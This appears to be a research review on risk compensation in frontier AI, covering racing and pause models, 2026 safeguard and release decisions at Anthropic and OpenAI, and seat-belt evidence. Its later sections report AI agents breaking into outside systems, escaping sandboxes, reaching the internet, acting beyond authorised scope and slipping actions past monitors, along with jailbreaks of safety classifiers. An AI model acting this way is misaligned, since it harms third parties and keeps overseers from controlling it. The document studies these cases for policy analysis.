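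The other main findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not predicted them. In a regression without interactions between the variables, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In a second regression, reported in the paper's supplement, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. If companies behave similarly, risk compensation could spread. When one company uses a new safeguard to justify a bolder release, others might follow, even if they would not have made the first move.

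The evidence on falling behind is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant only when the regression controlled for first-round choices, and then only barely (p = 0.048). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

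Even a robust result from this game would be weak evidence about AI companies. The players were individuals making quick choices over about ten rounds, whereas a company has managers, investors, regulators and a reputation to consider. Each player risked only their own earnings, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to the contest models. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also can't show how much competition contributed to the unsafe behaviour. A better test would compare people racing against a rival with people working alone, and then make the Unsafe option less dangerous for both groups.

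## When capability and safety advance together

In a one-shot contest, developers choose a level of performance once, and then a disaster either happens or doesn't. Real developers keep making this choice as their systems become more capable and safety methods improve. The outcome then depends on whether safety keeps up with capability and whether developers will wait when it doesn't.

### The peak of the safety tax

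A technology's safety tax is the spending on safety it requires, relative to spending on capability. The tax tends to peak while people are still solving the technology's one-off problems, then settle at the rate its recurring problems require. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers pay the tax. Almost anyone would pay 0.1%, but developers would need extraordinary coordination to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one, because almost all new work may have to go into safety for a while after a jump in capability. A long peak is harder to sustain than a short one. The long-run rate also matters, because competition has more time to weaken a permanent commitment.

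Suppose competing developers will spend at most 20 cents on safety for every dollar they spend on capability, and that keeping the technology safe takes 60 cents at the peak and 10 cents in the long run. A method that halves the long-run requirement saves money but prevents no harm, because developers would already spend the 10 cents. A method that cuts the peak to 20 cents keeps the technology safe throughout. Without it, developers go through the most dangerous period with a third of the safety spending they need, and a catastrophe then could kill everyone before the requirement falls. The long-run requirement would matter more if developers were willing to spend heavily on safety for a few years but not to keep spending even a small amount indefinitely.

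Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of risk has its own tax function. For a well-understood problem, these functions lie close together, so a little extra spending makes the technology much safer. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer that spends 20 cents instead of 60 can't tell whether it is accepting a small risk or a large one.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive safeguards for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe, which may let developers lower the peak. It would also weaken the common objection that a company that uses such safeguards will lose to one that doesn't.

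### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm in their model chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk lasts until the threshold catches up, even if the firms pause, because existing systems are still ahead of what safety methods can handle.

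On the trade-off curve, the safe stretch ends at the threshold. A higher g therefore delays the trade-off by an amount that grows every year, while a lower hazard beyond the threshold makes the trade-off less severe.

A firm's profit depends on both firms' capabilities:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β. When a firm races, its own progress makes its profit grow at rate α. When its rival races, its profit shrinks at rate β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

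Suppose that the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard beyond it is a constant λ. If they both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g, they face no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). If they both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. Pacing is at least as profitable as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

When the hazard is below this level, the firms can't keep pacing forever. Either firm could race and do at least as well as if both had raced, because the most its rival can do is race too.

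When the condition holds, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy. Racing is also an equilibrium unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets nothing back. Between the two limits, the firms may end up racing even though both would earn more by pacing.

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold just as profitable as the growing hazard does.

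The table uses invented numbers, with α at 40% a year, β at 20% a year and a constant hazard.

| Speed of safety, g | Pacing is possible if the hazard is at least | Racing is possible if the hazard is at most | Outcome at a hazard of 8% a year | Outcome at a hazard of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | Racing | Racing |
| 0.75 | 5% | 10% | Either | Racing |
| 0.9 | 2% | 4% | Pacing | Either |

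Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms lose less growth while waiting for the threshold to move, whereas a lower hazard beyond the threshold favours racing. If two firms are pacing when g is 0.75 and the hazard is 8%, a new method that cuts the hazard to 3% means pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Once the firms race, their probability of a disaster within ten years rises from zero to 26%. If they had already been racing, the same method would have lowered that probability from 55% to 26%. Research that raised g to 0.9 instead would have kept the pacing firms pacing and given the racing firms a reason to stop.

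With a constant hazard, both limits shrink toward zero as g approaches 1, so racing eventually stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g is to 1. When safety advances almost as fast as capability, racing firms move past the threshold very slowly, so they gain little by racing but also take on little extra risk. With the α and β above and a discount rate of 25% a year, racing always remains an equilibrium if a year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds no more than two percentage points to the annual hazard. If g is 0.99 and the hazard rises at that rate, the probability of a disaster is 1% after ten years and 22% after fifty.

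Firms already far past the threshold may not pace even when pacing is an equilibrium. They would have to pause for a long time, without growth, while their existing systems remained dangerous. A firm with a large lead also has a reason to keep going, because a pause lets its rival catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, the leader pauses only if safety is close enough behind capability, and the follower races until it catches up with the leader.

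Firms may also hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that cheats can race for the length of the lag and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the invented example, with g at 0.75, pacing is possible with a lag of up to about eight years if the hazard is 8%, but only about two years if the hazard is 6%. A less dangerous technology therefore makes pacing more vulnerable to secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on systems before deployment.

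The largest simplification is that g stays the same whatever the firms do. If researchers need more capable systems to learn how to control them, slowing the frontier would also slow the threshold, and pacing would take longer. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers may misjudge it.

### How much slower a common rule would be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan compares the speed of three competing labs with the speed they would choose together. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

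Safety has no threshold in this model. Researchers accumulate safety knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard at every level of capability:

hazard = (danger of current systems + danger of new capability) × exp(−S)

Current systems pose a danger for as long as they exist, and the danger from new capability depends on how fast the labs advance. When labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety, a year of research adds about one unit to S, which cuts the hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. If the labs advance more slowly, they have more knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more time at each level, exposed to the systems they already have.

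| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their joint profits. The labs can still finish in 69 months with a tiny research share because their total computing power doubles every six months.

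The labs race because each one requires a much larger safety gain to wait than they would require together. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up over the takeoff) by 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires 8.3 points because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and because an extra month lowers its chance of winning the market. Removing the contest for the market while labs still undercount the hazard closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the last 39%, so the contest and the undercounting raise risk mostly by strengthening each other.

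In the model, requiring every racing lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75.0% to 53.6%, while the common rule with the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%. The racing labs respond to the requirement by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. If their research share stayed the same, the risk would be about 46%, so their response cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. Gan finds similar risk compensation when safety research becomes more productive, with faster racing cancelling between 26% and 34% of the gain. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, would not slow the race in this model because it doesn't limit speed.

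One lab that slows down alone also reduces risk much less than a rule for everyone would. If it adopts the 0.06% research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the common-rule pace without any rule. Real open-source releases, however, arrive late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals can use them too.

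These numbers describe a scenario and are not predictions. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose the speed that produces those numbers. The model then calculates how far the labs would slow down under other conditions.

The direction of the result depends less on the assumptions than its size does. If the takeoff would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and the risk is 4%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but this prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the prize for winning is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and nothing else changes, racing labs use only 8% of their computing power for research and the risk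 is 49%.

The calibration fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed or the risk is below about 12%, because no strength of competition then makes the labs choose a 50% research share. The labs can still race in such cases. When Gan keeps the strength of competition fixed and shortens the takeoff to 12 months or less, they race at the maximum of 95%.

Slower progress may also achieve less than the model implies. In the calibration, researchers learn as much in a month with weak systems as with strong ones. If the most important lessons come only from strong systems, the months that the common rule adds early on would be worth less. The calculation also leaves out labs' income from customers during the takeoff, which could change how fast they want to go.

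### Stopping without sight or trust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why firms might fail to stop even when all of them want to.

Only the development of new technology is dangerous in this model, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. A firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends once a firm would no longer want to go further even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it and stop too.

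When news of a stop takes time to reach the other firm, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps creating danger for both. In the paper's numerical example, an active race has a hazard of 1 per unit of time, so a disaster takes one unit on average. Both firms would prefer to stop together at once. Yet if news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until the disaster. That threshold is 15 times the average time to disaster, so slow detection alone looks like a weak obstacle to stopping in this example.

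Distrust does more damage. Suppose the news takes two units of time on average, and each firm thinks its rival might never be willing to stop. If a firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, endless racing becomes less likely. At 50%, for example, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of never doing so.

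*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem between two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause. Under some conditions, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will keep racing and win.

When firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement to stop that a much larger improvement would have supported. In the same example, suppose two firms each see an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three units on average to arrive, they can agree to stop together, because waiting for proof of the other's stop would be too risky. If it takes one unit, waiting carries so little risk that neither firm stops, and both race until the disaster. If it takes half a unit, a firm may gain by stopping first, so an endless race is no longer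 certain.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider briefly what happens if the danger persists after firms stop. A firm then stops when

proportional gain in profit ≤ rise in hazard / (discount rate + current hazard)

For example, suppose the discount rate is 5% and the next step in technology would raise profit by 15% and the annual hazard by two percentage points. At a current hazard of 15%, the right-hand side is 10%, which is less than the profit gain, so the firm takes the step. At a current hazard of 5%, it is 20%, and the firm stops. A method that makes every system safer by the same amount therefore gives firms more reason to stop, because they have more future profit to lose. A method that reduces only the extra danger of the next step gives them more reason to take it.

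### What the extra time is used for

Extra time lowers risk only if something changes during that time. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40% if safety research continues. The 40% is another input from the AI Futures Project, and Gan used it to set how productive safety research is. If nobody learned anything during the pause, the risk would rise slightly to about 76% by the same formulas, because existing systems would have more time to cause a catastrophe.

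The timing of a pause also matters. In the same calibration, a 12-month pause halfway through the rise in capability lowers the risk only to about 67%. The same pause 90% of the way through raises it to 98%, because the labs then spend a year with extremely dangerous systems. The 98% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does, so a late pause only prolongs the most dangerous period.

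A delay in the trade-off curve also gives firms more time. In the model with a moving threshold, suppose g is 0.75 and a breakthrough suddenly raises the threshold by as much as a racing firm advances in a year. Two firms that were at the old threshold can then race for four years before they are in danger. After that, if nothing else has changed, they face the same hazard and the same choice between pacing and racing as before.

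They could use those four years to speed up safety research. At a hazard of 8%, raising g to 0.9 would remove the racing equilibrium. They could also set up inspections, which might cut the lag in detecting secret progress from ten years to a few months and so make pacing possible. If they only build more capable systems, they reach the same danger four years later.

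## What developers did when safeguards improved

In the single-developer model, safer methods lead to higher performance only if concern about safety was holding performance back. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI companies were under such "meaningful restraint" and thought they might push ahead as fast as they could until the technology brought either disaster or success.

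The same reader said that developers might one day hold back a lot, and that safety work from earlier years would then leave them less worried and less restrained. Trammell thought that restraint had a good chance of growing. If companies are restrained, some should be keeping working models from the public and releasing them more widely after their safeguards improve, whereas an unrestrained company would release its best model whatever the state of its safeguards.

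### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Trammell gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as his example of possible risk compensation. Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he argues that researchers needed a working basic method before they could make progress on harder alignment problems.

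Critics had told Christiano that the method made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. He replied that it had little effect on revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A method that makes models more useful can raise the performance limit even if nobody worries about safety, so this dispute is separate from risk compensation.

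OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. A commenter named Oliver argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano instead credited the chat format, the easy access and the public's failure to notice how good language models had become. He later accepted the $10 billion figure as plausible, given that it was a small share of total AI investment. He estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

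It is hard to identify a system that OpenAI was withholding until human feedback made it safe. The company already sold developers access to text-davinci-002, a related model it had trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning. But opening a chatbot to everyone greatly increased deployment, and Oliver gave a reason to think safety had been an obstacle. He said the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things, which human feedback made easier. Someone replying in the thread blamed the weakness of the earlier models instead.

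Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a rough comparison. Oliver cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after human feedback, and he took its erratic behaviour as evidence that human feedback was commercially important. If the guess is right, the case is also some evidence that developers without human feedback would not have held back their products, because Microsoft released the chatbot without it.

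Human feedback may also have done little for safety at a fixed level of performance. Christiano thinks a model trained on human feedback is probably no more dangerous than an equally useful one trained by imitation, but he suspects the difference is small and says it needs testing. The ChatGPT case therefore fits the reader's objection better than it fits risk compensation. The evidence is weak, because Christiano had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out and his essay does not describe how the company decided to release it.

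### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous. It gave access only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

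On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview under two names. It released Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards, and Fable 5, the same model with all the safeguards, to the public at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

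The main change was a new set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. Participants in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

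Anthropic did some of the safety work because it wanted to release the model soon. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Unlike the developer in Trammell's model, Anthropic built the safeguards itself so that it could release its AI model. So when a release follows a better safeguard, the developer isn't necessarily responding to unexpected good news about safety.

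A few days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry. If so, the entire safety gain was used to release a more capable model at about the same risk as older ones. The comparison also sets a different standard from the one in April, which was to reliably prevent misuse, whatever other developers did. A developer that only has to match the industry can take more risk whenever its competitors do.

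Total risk can rise even if the risk per user stays similar. Suppose 1,000 people at each of the 200 partners could use the restricted model, and 200 million people can use the public one. The public model then has 1,000 times as many potential users, so its safeguards must cut misuse per person by at least 99.9% to keep the total from rising. They would have to prevent even more if the partners' staff were less likely than the public to misuse the model. However, the partners had about two months before the public release to fix flaws in important software, which left attackers with fewer flaws to exploit.

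The classifiers also allowed Anthropic to release a model that was better at many things the classifiers don't cover. Anthropic says it accepted more false alarms to make Fable's other capabilities widely available. For instance, Fable 5 can work unattended for longer than earlier Claude models, and a cyber classifier does little to prevent accidents in ordinary office work. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. But even if mistakes are no more frequent, each could do more damage if the model works for longer before anyone checks it. A safeguard against one harm can therefore increase the risk of another by making a wider release acceptable.

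Three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and it disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing the model. Without the government's order, Anthropic would have kept the model available.

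Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make the model even harder to use for defence. Compared with the launch, the public got the same model with stronger protection and slightly lower performance, so this release was not risk compensation.

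Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, is better at cybersecurity than Fable 5. Anthropic therefore widened the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It also improved the classifiers enough that they raised fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, 60% fewer according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*. Anthropic thus used the better classifiers partly for protection and partly for performance. Whether the risk fell depends on how much more damage Fable 5.1 could do when a harmful request gets through.

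### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

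On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. In one test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI nevertheless considered its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, it released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days.

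OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitors can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

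By these figures, a jailbreak attempt gets past Astra's refusal training 8.5% of the time and Sol's 41% of the time. If a successful attempt does more than about 4.8 times as much harm with Astra as with Sol, the expected harm per attempt is higher with Astra despite its better training. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if the attempts are independent, ten of them have a 59% chance of at least one success against Astra. OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring should reduce these chances, but *Path to Astra* does not estimate the risk that remains with all the safeguards combined.

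OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing an assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is strong evidence of an improvement on that test. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to explain how the test related to the model's training, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

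Astra is a clear but limited case of restraint. OpenAI held the model back for several weeks and kept some functions restricted after release, but soon offered most of its capabilities to a wide market. The company also had commercial reasons to release it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. OpenAI expected the initial safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and planned to reduce interruptions and widen access over time. If it does so as its classifiers improve, some of the benefit will go into performance.

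### When safeguards fell short

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Guest and colleagues had warned about such accidents during development.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources toward safety. In August, OpenAI said much of the work covered by its strictest security rules remained paused and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On 28 August, it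 restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack the new defences. The agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

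OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes the offline environments the company built. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

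OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The decision suggests that Astra's better behaviour did not fully carry over to this successor. However, a company interested only in sales might have made the same choice, because customers would dislike an agent that does things they have not authorised.

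Other companies held work back too. TechSpot reported that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations after earlier Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems, then restarted them with more containment and monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

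These cases are good evidence that developers sometimes hold back for safety. They fit Trammell's prediction that restraint would grow with capability, although most of the pauses lasted only weeks. A two-week pause shows that a company will accept a short delay to reduce a risk, but not that it would wait a year or give up a much more valuable system if the safety problem proved harder.

### Distinguishing the explanations

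Better safeguards led developers to deploy or train more in several of these cases, as risk compensation predicts. But a developer that plans to release a system once it meets a fixed safety standard would do the same. Under either explanation, the developer would have held back longer without the safeguard. However, a fixed standard limits how much risk the developer accepts, while a developer that weighs risk against performance may accept more when it has more to gain.

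| How the developer decides | If a safeguard works better than expected | If a safeguard works worse than expected | Risk accepted as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | Releases the same system, with lower risk | Releases the same system, with higher risk | No limit |
| Requires a fixed level of safety | May release earlier or more widely | Delays or restricts the release | At or below the standard |
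| Weighs risk against performance | May release earlier or more widely | May delay or restrict the release | Can rise if the gains are larger |

The 2026 record is evidence against the first row for Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for cyber risks. To tell which of the other two rows describes them better, researchers would need estimates of the remaining risk at each release, in the same units and for the same harm. Refusal rates are not enough, because a refusal prevents more harm when the model is more capable.

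A developer's decision should also be compared with what it would have done without better safeguards. Fable 5 with classifiers is probably safer than Fable 5 without them, but releasing it may create more risk than leaving the model with 200 partners. OpenAI's resumed training is safer than the same training would have been without better containment, but more dangerous than no training at all. A company's public statement at release can't establish what it would have done without the safeguards, because the company has an interest in presenting its decision as safe.

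Companies' internal plans would provide better evidence. Before testing a safeguard, a company could record what it will release if the test succeeds or fails, and how much risk it will accept. Suppose it plans to release a model to the public if a classifier works, but only to 200 partners if the classifier fails. Researchers could then compare the estimated risks of those two releases. If the company had planned a public release either way, the classifier reduced the risk without leading to a wider release.

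Companies often improve safeguards to carry out a release they have already planned, so unexpected results would be especially useful. If a new classifier works much better than the company forecast, a sudden expansion of access is more likely to be a response to it. Researchers could also compare developers that adopt the same safeguard at different times, though a few companies with a few major releases a year provide little data. Outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood could help by keeping dated copies of release plans and risk estimates from before each safeguard test, then comparing them with what the company releases.

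## How users respond when a system becomes safer

Users decide how often to use an AI system and how closely to watch it, and both choices can change when the system becomes safer. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where economists have looked for risk compensation since the 1970s.

### Harm per use and the number of uses

The harm from a deployed system is

total harm = number of uses × harm per use

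If an AI system causes one harmful incident in every 10,000 uses, it will cause 100 incidents a year at a million uses. If a new safeguard cuts the rate to one in 50,000, and people come to trust the system and use it 8 million times a year, it will cause 160 incidents a year, even though each use is five times as safe as before.

Total harm falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than safety per use improves. In this example, the break-even point is 5 million uses. But some of the growth might have happened without the safeguard. If use would have reached 6 million anyway, the old system would have caused 600 incidents, so the safeguard prevented 440 even though incidents rose from one year to the next.

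The benefits also grow with use. If each use is worth $1 and each incident costs $5,000, the net benefit rises from $500,000 to $7.2 million a year. But this gain does little for victims who never use the system.

Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an official estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2025, the second-lowest rate on record. Yet 36,640 people died, because Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles. If the death rate per mile fell by 20% and people drove 25% more, the number of deaths would stay the same.

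Growth in use can also take years to appear. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and found that measurable safety improvements often came with new harms. One of its examples is that people may travel more miles in autonomous vehicles, an increase that is slower to appear and harder to measure than an immediate safety gain.

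Users can also change the harm per use, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage an accident does. A seat belt reduces the damage, but a driver who feels safer and speeds up makes an accident more likely.

### Seat belts and airbags

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the first American car safety rules. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the features the government made mandatory in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman compared the actual number of deaths with his estimate of deaths without the rules, and found no reduction. By his account, drivers had more accidents but each did less harm. His data also suggested that the rules saved some people inside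 cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how well a researcher can predict how many people would have died without the rules. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) also used data over time and found some compensation, but much less than the devices' direct benefit. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

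American states adopted seat-belt laws at different times, which made a better test possible. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a car's seat belts can't protect. If wearing a seat belt makes drivers more careless, more of these people should die.

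Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. They reproduced some earlier results that suggested compensation, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for people being more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. However, three of four alternative estimates that gave more weight to states with more people showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from weaker to stronger enforcement. Some compensation may therefore exist, but it is too small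 or too uneven to appear consistently.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think compensation still matters a great deal. They compare the 40% to 60% reduction in deaths from seat belts in laboratory tests and studies of crashes with the reduction of about 10% in studies of whole states. Studies of crashes leave out every trip that ended safely, so they can't show whether wearing a belt changed the driver's chance of crashing.

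This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the higher figures measure how much a belt protects its wearer, while some of the lower ones measure how deaths respond when belt use rises by a given percentage. A rough calculation puts Cohen and Einav's estimates on the same scale. If 35,000 occupants die a year at 68% belt use, and each extra percentage point of use saves 136 lives, about 44,000 would die if nobody wore a belt and 31,000 if everybody did, a reduction of 31%. The lower end of their range gives about 17%. Belts therefore seem to save fewer lives on the road than in the laboratory, but careless driving may not be the reason. Maheshri and Winston themselves note that safer drivers may be more likely to wear belts, and such drivers have fewer crashes in which a belt could help.

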